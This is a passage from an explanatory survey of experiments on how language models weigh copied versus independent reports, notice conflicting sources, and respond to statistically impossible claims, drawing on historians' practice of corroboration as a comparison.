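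The researchers also looked at why 150 of the linked pairs matched. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers partly checked them. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same news-agency story. Another 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced the same press release. The software wrongly matched 27 pairs that shared only text such as a login page. Ignoring such text removed all but three of these matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

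Shared ownership was almost as common a cause as agency copy. It is harder to spot because agency stories often carry a credit, while the names of two papers with the same owner may not show the connection.

### Four models and an invented birthplace

The main experiment used claims about invented people, such as that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. Metales and colleagues told each model to act as a careful fact-checker, gave it one or more single-sentence reports attributed to invented newspapers, and asked whether the claim was true or false. The models had no other evidence, and without any report they accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows how often they accepted 80 false claims.

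| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so these figures measure how readily they believed the reports, not how well they spotted lies. Believing one newspaper about somebody's birthplace can be reasonable. The jump in acceptance from one report to three identical ones, which took phi4 from 21% to 90%, is much harder to defend. An editor who reprints a story may vouch for it a little, but hardly enough to justify an increase that large.

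Phi4's acceptance rate still jumped when it could also answer "Unsure", from 33% of the claims given one report to 96% given three copies, so having to answer true or false did not cause the jump. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a larger effect with this option than in the table, where its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. It accepted 11% of the claims given one report, 59% given three copies and all of them given three differently worded reports.

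The two smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. phi4 sometimes ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but excluding those answers only raises its acceptance rate from 50% to 61%. Input length doesn't explain phi4's drop either, because the model still accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

### What the models were responding to

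Metales and colleagues then varied details of the prompt. When all three copies came from the same newspaper, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Evidently Llama was responding to the number of newspaper names, and phi4 to both the names and the repetition. Neither names nor repetition is a good guide to whether reports are independent, since nearly every copied article in the real sample appeared under a different newspaper's name.

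Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording. It accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, although rewording a claim adds no evidence for it. Adding a note that the three versions were rewrites of one story cut its acceptance rate to 36%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4 still accepted at least 97% of the claims.

Some models could use provenance details without an explicit warning. When a table listed the same wire-story number beside each copy, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1% of the claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash 49% and Llama 3.2 42%. The table worked better than the note for Flash and Llama, and only phi4 ignored both.

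However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the note looks too strong. Three copies of a report are worth one report, so its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. Instead, it fell to zero for both true and false claims. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. The two-way choice exaggerates the problem, though. When Gemini could also answer "Unsure", it did so for 89% of claims with one report and for all claims with copies and the note, which is much closer to correct discounting.

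A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. Attributing the copies to famous news organizations did not help either. phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted identical reports less often when they came from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News than when they came from invented papers. A historian might also suspect a common source if three rival organizations published exactly the same sentence.

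### Removing copies before the model reads them

Because some models ignored the note, Metales and colleagues used software to group the reports into chains of copies and show the model only the earliest report from each chain. They first tested this in a simulation in which a small model kept learning from the news and one of the four larger models decided which claims the small model should learn. Each copied lie appeared in one original report and ten reprints.

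When shown one report per chain, the larger models accepted copied lies less often, by 10 to 24 percentage points. They also accepted fewer true claims, by at most 4.2 points on average. The gain was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually accepted the first report anyway.

A single mistake by the software could undo much of the benefit, because a missed copy looked like a second source. The software recognized 92% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies the chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

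When three language models each reworded the same 200 articles, this software linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a check based on names, numbers, dates and quotations. The software treated a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were new. The check caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, or 74% when phi4 had also invented extra details to disguise them.

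A test of the improved software used 15,084 real articles with claims inserted into them. The table shows the share of claims that phi4 and Llama 3.2 accepted with every report and with one report per chain.

| Type of claim | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied lie | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded lie | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
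| Reworded lie with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lie from colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claim | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result for copied lies makes the method look better than it is, because the same kind of text matching had been used to find those copies. This bias doesn't affect the results for reworded lies. Llama 3.2 stopped accepting many more true claims than phi4 did, apparently because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

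The software had almost no effect on collusion, in which separate sources agree on a lie without copying each other's text. Historians face the same difficulty with honest witnesses who have talked to each other. Mulliken's company could have discussed their memories before swearing their deposition, and comparing the wording would not show how much they had.

The check also missed most copying in ordinary journalism. It recognized only 17% of the pairs in which people had reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It rarely made the opposite mistake, wrongly linking one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

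Software can also mistake conflicting reports for copies. Metales and colleagues point out that a report of a minister confirming something can contain the same names as a report of the minister denying it. If the software treated them as copies and kept only the earlier one, it would hide the disagreement from the model.

A simple counting rule could not replace judgment. The rule accepted only claims with two apparently separate chains. It let through 99% of the colluding lies and blocked half of the true claims, since many true stories begin with a single report.

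Recording the history of each claim would avoid some of this guesswork. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) uses a method from scholars of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad, who judge a report partly by the chain of people who passed it on. Its system counts reports as corroboration only when their chains are independent, and it correctly found no corroboration in a control case where the chains shared an earlier source. The system needs a recorded chain to apply this rule, and most news articles don't come with one.

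### Discounting copies when told

Corroboration requires a reader to discount copies that somebody has already identified, to detect copying unaided, and to seek an independent source when the available documents all trace back to the same one. The experiments on these abilities have used different models, and the newest models have mostly been tested on discounting identified copies.

The strongest model in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shao and colleagues tested two much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on problems with six reports from two sources. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly their errors were related. Across 5,952 answers, the two models differed from the exact probability by more than 0.001 only three times. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did much worse. When three reports were certain to agree because they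 shared one source, it counted them as about 2.9 independent reports.

These problems are more like the calculation at the start of this section than like reading newspapers. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description, Opus and Sol still gave related reports less weight. They matched the probability based on the full figures less often, but they could hardly have matched it every time without those figures.

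The same study shows that telling models to "count each source once" is risky. The instruction greatly reduced Haiku's error when reports were copies. But when reports from one source contained independent errors, it made Opus, Sol and Haiku less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. A historian wouldn't ignore the second of two letters just because the same person wrote both.

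Models also have to give the independence of reports enough weight when other evidence competes with it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested thirteen models on invented disputes, using prompts that identified the original observation behind each report. In one comparison, when two speakers relied on separate observations rather than the same one, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

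In another set of cases, the researchers varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence. Independence still shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol may have relied on past accuracy instead, since swapping two sources' accuracy records in a separate test reversed all its choices. The disputes had no single correct answer, so a small shift isn't necessarily a mistake, but the results show that a model that uses independence in one setting may not use it in another.

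A model that discounts copied reports on request also depends on accurate labels. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changed the weight of evidence even when nothing in the conversation authenticated it. Someone who controls the label could therefore get a model to discount a good report by labeling it a copy, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the note suggests.

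### Detecting copying unaided

Medical papers provide a harder test than identical news reports, because several papers with different titles, authors and findings can come from one clinical trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 papers on three treatments, including the migraine drug erenumab. The model first received a report of the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of the same trial or a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

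When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers came from an independent trial, it answered correctly in all ten attempts for each treatment. But when they asked it in separate conversations to judge the combined evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all fifteen attempts. It treated exact repeats, however, as adding nothing in all 45 attempts.

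GPT-5.5 could apparently recognize the papers' shared origin but didn't account for it when weighing the evidence. An instruction to group papers by trial reduced its errors on two further treatments from four in five attempts to none, and it still credited papers from independent trials. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the instruction. These comparisons covered only five treatments, and repeating a problem tests a model's consistency more than it adds evidence.

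Splitting one source into several records can also give it more weight. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented 160 words from one document to four small open-weight models, either as one record or as four. The words and their order stayed the same, but dividing them into four records raised their influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. A retrieval system that cuts documents into chunks may therefore create false corroboration even when no article has been copied.

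Liu and colleagues also prove that no reader can always tell from the text alone whether documents share an origin, because documents with different histories can have the same wording. Two identical sentences might come from one agency story or from two reporters quoting the same official record. If the documents don't show which happened, a model's failure to tell doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of ability.

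### Seeking an independent source

A historian who reached this limit would look for other sources. If they learned that Pitcairn's story of the first shot had reached Ezra Stiles through several other people, the obvious next step would be to find an account from someone else who was on the common. The experiments in this section couldn't test that step, because they all gave the models a fixed set of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro could sensibly answer "Unsure" about Ta Tasken, but it couldn't search for the birth record.

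The ability to tell copied reports from independent ones matters more for a search assistant, because it can keep looking. The assistant would have to detect that its results come from the same original source and then change its search, perhaps to look for the court, registry or witness that could confirm the claim. Searching for the same words again would probably turn up more copies.

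## Experiments on whether models notice and report a disagreement

If asked who fired first at Lexington, a historian would set out the rival accounts and say who gave each one. To answer well, the historian would also say which account has better support and how much doubt remains.

Search assistants often face questions that call for an answer like this. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2025) found that Google Search could return conflicting pages for as many as 25% of unambiguous questions. But most experiments test only one or two parts of the historian's answer.

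### From choosing an answer to describing a conflict

Early research on knowledge conflicts mostly asked whether a model would follow its memory or the text in its input. *ECON* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes how this research developed. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages, and Chen and colleagues (2022) changed the meaning of passages in other ways. Xie and colleagues (2023) also studied evidence that contradicted a model's memory, and *ConflictRAG* (2026) used 2,000 such cases from their dataset. These experiments could measure how much a model relied on its memory and how much on the text. But a model can follow either one without considering who wrote the text or whether anyone else confirms it, so its answer alone doesn't show that it weighed the sources.

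To study conflicts between documents, Cheng and colleagues had a language model write pairs of passages that supported different answers, then tested whether other models could recognize the contradiction. With single-sentence passages, GPT-4 caught 66% of the conflicts and Claude 3 Sonnet caught 73%. Both models rarely reported a conflict that wasn't there. In a separate test with longer passages, GPT-4 caught 71% of the conflicts when the passages differed on one fact out of four, and 98% when they differed on two.

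The researchers then gave two Claude 3 models 120 questions with conflicting passages and sorted the answers by hand. Sonnet picked a side without a reasonable explanation in 24% of its answers, and the smaller Haiku in 38%. Many of the other answers pointed out the conflict and declined to choose, or accepted both possibilities. The models seldom chose by judging how reliable the content or source was, which is the category closest to sourcing. Sonnet did this in 9% to 11% of its answers and Haiku in 3% to 7%, depending on whether the model already favored one of the two answers.

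Cheng and colleagues call that kind of choice "risky" because a model may be relying on its own biased knowledge. They prefer answers that leave the decision to the user. Historians would mostly disagree, since judging reliability is a large part of their work. The worry is more reasonable in this experiment, because the passages had no real authors to assess.

Later benchmarks used web material. One by Yuan and colleagues, in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tests how well models reason over conflicting web references. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups it with tests in which models receive conflicting evidence and must detect or reconcile the disagreement.

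### Text against structured data

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between text and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in short triples such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". Its benchmark, called ConflictQA like Xie and colleagues' dataset, includes 802 simple questions that a model could answer from either source alone. The researchers falsified the triples or the text, warned twelve models that the evidence might conflict, and asked for the answer. The table shows how often five of the models gave exactly the right answer.

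| Model | No conflict | False triples | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

All five models did worse when the triples were false, so they seem to have relied more on the triples than on the text. They showed little sign that they could identify which source was wrong. A model that can answer 87% of the questions and follows the triples 62% of the time, whether or not they are true, would score 33% with false triples (0.38 × 87%) and 54% with false text (0.62 × 87%). GPT-5.1's scores are very close to these.

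The models had little evidence for choosing between the sources, though. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, neither source has an author or a date. The triple correctly gives New York City as the place where Nixon died, while a false passage gives Los Angeles. GPT-4o first answered with both cities, which doesn't count as an exact match. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it chose Los Angeles because the passage was more detailed. Detail alone is a poor reason to believe a source, and a historian who knew nothing else about Nixon's death would have done better to report both cities and explain the conflict.

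Zhao and colleagues also had models list the possible answers and explain each one before choosing. On the simple questions, this raised GPT-4o's score from 32.7% to 43.1% when the triples were false but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was false. The method seems to have removed GPT-4o's preference for triples without helping it recognize the false source. On 430 harder questions that required combining the two sources, GPT-4o improved in both conditions, so the method may have helped its judgment there.

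### Claims from users and from documents

Users' claims can also conflict with both the documents and the model's memory. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. They recorded each model's own answer, then added a right or wrong claim attributed to the user, a document or both. They kept the wording similar so that any difference in the models' answers would come mainly from the attribution.

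Documents influenced the models more than users did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. On the common-sense questions, for example, a correct claim from a document multiplied GPT-4o-mini's odds of answering correctly by about 18, and one from a user by about 12. On average, Llama models slightly favored users before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and favored documents after it.

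Most models accepted good corrections but also gave up correct answers too easily. In one set of results, they adopted a document's correct answer 90% of the time when their own was wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 31% of the time when a document contradicted it. When the claim came from a user instead, the figures were 87% and 41%. Li and colleagues classify between 67% and 96% of the models as "impressionable", depending on the question set and the source of the claim.

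The label "document" doesn't indicate who wrote the claim or how the writer could know, so it is a weak reason to prefer that claim. If the user had witnessed an event, a historian might well trust the user more. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so the experiment shows what changed their answers but not whether they would have mentioned the disagreement.

### Recalling both accounts from memory

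In ElephantBench, Pan and colleagues had models answer from memory, without documents. They collected 1,094 questions on which web pages disagreed and checked that independent sources supported each answer. They told the models to give every value they remembered if reputable sources differed. For full credit, a model had to include all the documented answers and no wrong ones.

Kimi-K3 did best of the 32 models, with complete answers to 52.4% of the questions. It gave only one of the accounts on another 45.3% and failed on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave complete answers to about 50%. These models nearly always recalled something about the fact, but they left out a rival account almost half the time. The questions cover only 402 separate disagreements, so the test is less varied than the number of questions suggests.

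Models gave complete answers more often when the less common account appeared on more web pages. An increase of one standard deviation in this exposure was associated with a rise of about 15 percentage points in complete answers. Pan and colleagues measured exposure in a public collection of web text, not in the models' actual training data, and the result is only a correlation. If it reflects how models learn, it is a problem for historical questions, because a source as valuable as Barker's diary may appear on few websites.

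Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, but it slightly lowered the shares of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Without reasoning, the smallest model gave 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year and added that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it gave only 1818 and added that biographies and official records consistently confirmed it. Douglass wrote in the *Narrative* that he had no accurate knowledge of his age, so the answer without reasoning was closer to what a historian would write.

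In other cases, giving both values equal standing would be misleading. One question is how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. One source gives 78 and another 80, and no model gave both. Pan and colleagues describe this as a corrected tally, so a historian would give the corrected number and might mention the earlier one. Another question is whether the designers Domenico Dolce and Stefano Gabbana received an active or a suspended prison sentence. One report mentions a 20-month suspended sentence and the other omits the word "suspended" but gives the same length, which looks more like an oversight than a rival account.

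Some of the best answers explained why the values differed. Eighteen models gave complete answers about Mother Teresa's birth date, typically saying that she was born on 26 August 1910 and baptized the next day. But an answer can count as complete on this test without explaining the difference or identifying who reported each value, both of which a historian would do.

### Scoring whether an answer admits a conflict

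Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, proposed a way to measure whether a written answer takes account of disagreement in its documents. Software splits the answer into separate claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. It then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

*Conflict count = claims that some documents support and others contradict ÷ all claims*

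*Conflict ratio = the average, across all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)*

Suppose a model reads Warren's letter, Mulliken's deposition, Barker's diary and Lister's narrative, then writes that there was a fight at Lexington and that the British fired first. All four documents support the first claim, while two support the second and two contradict it. One of the two claims has conflicting evidence, so the conflict count is 0.5. The ratio is the average of 0 and 2/4, or 0.25. In the researchers' own example, four of six claims have conflicting evidence, so the count is 0.67; the ratio is 0.38. An older measure would give that answer a perfect score, because each claim has at least one supporting document.

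An answer that says the witnesses disagree can score zero, because a document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it. But the score depends on how the software divides the sentences into claims. Suppose it finds three: there was a fight, the militiamen blamed the British, and British officers blamed the militia. If it counts each of the last two as taking a side, the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and the answer that names its witnesses would score worse than the one that simply blames the British.

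This may have happened in the researchers' main experiment, in which three models wrote short reports on 100 topics from conflicting web pages. GPT-5.4 Mini's conflict count was 0.513 with a plain prompt, 0.504 with an instruction to hedge, and 0.502 with detailed rules that included attributing information to its sources. Qwen3-32B's count rose from 0.539 with the plain prompt to 0.558 with the detailed rules. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules led the models to write more sentences reporting what each source said, and that the software counted those sentences as one-sided claims. It is therefore unclear from the scores whether the models ignored the instructions or followed them and got no credit.

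There is stronger evidence that the software can recognize conflicts. With Gemini 3.5 Flash doing the labeling, it found 90% of the conflicts in a test of 2,293 examples, and 98% of those it flagged were real according to the test's labels. Strong recent models can evidently recognize most contradictions when asked to look for them, even if they don't always mention them in their own answers.

Telling a model about a conflict can also improve its answer. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the researchers told the model about any detected conflicts and had it answer again. Among the questions with conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed only 3% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

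In one failure from this experiment, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After receiving the conflict signal, it changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative documents said that chewing gum was illegal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats every document as equally reliable, so it can detect a disagreement but not which side deserves more trust.

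### When an answer should give both sides

An answer should treat both sides as credible on Lexington but not on Kyshtym. ConflictScore, ConflictQA and ElephantBench each apply a single rule to both kinds of case, whether that rule is to admit the conflict, find the true answer or give all the accounts.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) defines a proper response for each type of disagreement. Its dataset has 458 questions, with about nine search results each on average, and people with linguistic expertise classified how the results were related. The models received each page's address and title, its date if available, and a relevant extract. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, gave the proper response.

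| Relation between the results | Questions | Proper response | Plain prompt | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | Give the current or accurate answer | 74.2% | 80.3% |

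Gemini could describe a debate when told there was one, but with a plain prompt it often gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily toward one side. Asking it to identify the type of conflict before answering raised its score on conflicting opinions to 73.3%. The same step slightly lowered its score on questions with no conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%, possibly because looking for disagreement sometimes leads a model to find it where none exists.

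A model can also give a correct answer alongside a wrong one. Asked for the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, one model gave both 4 April and 30 May 2017. The first date was correct, and the second, according to another search result, was the date of the last episode. A careful reader could have explained the mistake instead of reporting two release dates.

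Cattan and colleagues scored the benchmark's only five cases of misinformation together with 62 cases of outdated information. A model can often handle outdated information by choosing the newest page, so the combined score is weak evidence of whether it can reject an unreliable source. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) tests that ability more directly, with questions on which the conflicting sources differ in credibility. It reports that models resolved these conflicts better when they had background information about the media outlets.

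The scoring rules in other benchmarks don't suit settled and disputed questions equally well. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) gives no credit to a model that lists the right answer among several possibilities, which makes sense for a settled fact but would be useless for Lexington. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) asks models to list all the valid answers and identify which pairs conflict, so it can distinguish a real dispute from several compatible answers. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels its conflict cases by whether a responsible answer should be direct, explain the disagreement or decline to decide. These labels matter because the source-label experiments found that most models rarely decline, even when they have no basis for choosing.

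Neutrality can be the wrong standard even for an open dispute. Cattan and colleagues put questions without a historical consensus in the same category as conflicting opinions, so by their standard the proper response to the Lexington question would be a neutral summary. A historian would also describe the disagreement, but would add that Barker's diary is better evidence than the *London Gazette*. Under the benchmark's rule, an answer that included that judgment might not get credit.

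## Reasoning traces and internal measurements: noticing a flaw and acting on it

A model can notice that a source is unsound and rely on it anyway, and someone who reads only the final answer might not find out. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley of Amazon looked for signs of this in reasoning traces and inside the models, and measured how far one source moved a model's answer.

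### One analyst against three other sources

Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1. They wrote workplace conversations in which four sources gave different figures, then asked each model for a single best estimate. The sources were a senior colleague, an institution such as a bank, an in-house analyst and an outside party such as a customer. The figures estimated the share of customers a company had kept, the return on an advertising campaign, or how common a disease was in a county.

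The researchers varied how the analyst presented the figure. The table shows the six versions for an estimate that the company had kept 75% of its customers.

| Presentation | What came with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A mention of the analyst's own model |
| Sound method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same data and a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
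| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same data and an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% |
| Unsuitable method | Technical jargon that didn't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, statistics | The same jargon and a measure of statistical fit |

A confidence interval shows how far off an estimate might be because it comes from a sample. With 2,400 accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the impossible one would require about eight million accounts.

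The *Source Preference Index* measures how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources toward the analyst:

*Source Preference Index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)*

On this index, a model that ignored the analyst would score 0, and one that adopted the analyst's figure would score 1. In one conversation, the other sources gave 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of 82.3%. The analyst gave 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Sonnet settled on 52% to 55%. At 52%, the index is (52 − 82.3) ÷ (49 − 82.3), or 0.91, and at 55% it is 0.82.

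### How much the impossible statistics counted

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sound method moved the models most of the way toward the analyst's figure, while jargon hardly moved them. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should have added none.

The researchers tested whether the models could spot the flaws by showing them the analyst's claim alone and asking for a statistical review. All six models criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw. The models caught the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. The flaw in the disease claim was a correlation of 0.97 between two kinds of data. Five models caught it at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 caught it only 20%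 of the time.

No model caught the flaw in the advertising analysis more than 23% of the time. The analyst compared 14 regions and reported a p-value of 0.00003, but the test could not produce a p-value below about 0.0003, because there are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two equal groups.

The 74% figure therefore combines flaws that most models could recognize with one they usually couldn't. The table shows, for each topic, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on Opus's estimate, averaged over conversations with different amounts of agreement. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%.

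| Topic | Flaw caught when shown alone | Share with no statistics | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers kept | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Disease | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |

On the customers topic, the analyst had no more influence with an impossible interval than with no statistics, which is how Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should respond. The same was true for Sonnet, and GPT-5.4 came within one percentage point. In a separate test on this topic, Opus named the analyst as the most credible source 98% of the time when the statistics were valid and 52% when they were impossible. The strongest models evidently acted on the flaw in some cases.

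The disease results are better evidence that models notice a flaw without acting on it, because all six gave the analyst more influence when the correlation was suspect than when it was valid. However, the suspect correlation of 0.97 may not be strictly impossible. The researchers put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations as high as 0.87. If 0.97 were genuine, it would be a good reason to trust the analyst more.

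The review also changed two things at once, removing the other sources and adding an instruction to look for errors. Either change could explain the drop in detection.

### Doubts in the reasoning traces

Another language model read the traces and recorded whether each one questioned the analyst's statistics and whether it endorsed the analyst. The researchers had no access to GPT-5.4's traces. Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its traces about customers, and still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. Opus questioned it in 15%, and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. On the other two topics, each model questioned the statistics in at most 6.3% of its traces.

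These rates are rough. One of the researchers read 100 traces and found doubts in 24. The judging model found doubts in 21 of the same 100, but both found doubts in only 13.

In the conversation about the 49% estimate, Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" but then decided to give the analyst "significant weight". Opus suggested that the 0.97 correlation in a disease claim might come from overfitting, meaning the analyst's model matched its own data too closely. It then cited the same correlation as a strength. OLMo suspected an error or "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one gives a small p-value) but carried on because the user had provided the data.

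Opus contradicted itself, but relying on a source after noticing a flaw isn't always a mistake. An analyst who gives an impossible interval by mistake may still have the best available estimate. In one advertising trace, Sonnet reasoned that the analyst's experiment was the strongest evidence but that the stated uncertainty was probably too small. A historian who found an impossible date in a diary might also keep using the rest, though with more care. The models couldn't ask the analyst to check the figures, and their instructions to help a team aggregate estimates gave them little encouragement to reject one.

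### Conflicts of interest and rank

The experiment also varied whether the conversation disclosed a source's conflict of interest, which is close to what historians mean by bias. Disclosure raised the index by 0.018 on average, while adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised it by 0.445. Seven in eight conversations contained at least one disclosure, but the researcher who read 100 traces found only three that mentioned a conflict.

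This is weak evidence that models ignore motives, because many of the disclosures weren't about motives. One clearly was, since it said an advertising agency had used its favorable results to ask for twice the fee. But the "conflict" for the disease analyst was sometimes that the same forecasting method had predicted an earlier surge two weeks before the state did, which is a reason to trust the method.

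The average could also hide real effects, because a disclosure about the analyst should lower the index while one about another source should raise it, and the two could cancel out. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the question more directly in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* They found that models discounted biased sources in controlled experiments, but much less consistently with real online advertisements.

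In half of the conversations, the senior colleague hinted at their rank by mentioning something like an upcoming meeting with the other partners, but this made practically no difference to the index on average. The hint was faint, so the result doesn't show that a famous name would have equally little effect.

### Telling the models to check

Pradhan and Goley then tried three instructions. Asking the models to think critically about all the sources had little effect. Asking them to verify that the statistics were consistent lowered their trust in impossible statistics, but also in valid ones. The last instruction gave them a checklist of the exact problems to look for, such as intervals too narrow for the sample. The table shows the index with and without the checklist when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

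| Model | Impossible statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid statistics | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics grew in all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28. GPT-5.4 lost much of its trust in the impossible statistics and very little in the valid ones, although Sonnet lost a lot of trust in valid statistics. The researchers conclude that the instructions produced blanket skepticism, which is too strong a conclusion for the checklist. They acknowledge that the checklist is unrealistic, because somebody has to know the flaws in advance.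 The results still show that the models could partly separate good statistics from bad ones while reading several sources.

A warning can also make a model stop judging a source. In an experiment from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), researchers warned a model that people's reports were not always accurate. When the model did assess a reporter, its trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But it declined to assess reporters described as Black 72% of the time, up from 34%, and those described as white 37% of the time, up from 13%. The warning widened an unfair gap between the two groups from 21 to 35 percentage points.

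Newer models still have trouble weighing evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judge biological hypotheses from up to sixteen experimental results. Both models ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their stated probabilities were so far off that answering 50% every time would have scored about as well. All the results came from real experiments, so this test doesn't show whether newer models would catch an impossible statistic.

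### Measurements inside the models

As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the model to the next. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from these numbers. Pradhan and Goley's probes used the average activations for two kinds of message, such as those with sound methods and those with unsuitable ones, and sorted new messages by which average they resembled more. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it.

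The researchers built each probe on one topic and tested it on another, in both Qwen and OLMo. Each probe's score is how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe for methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, and it still worked after the researchers removed the effects of message length and jargon. Both models seem to have a general way of representing whether a method sounds appropriate.

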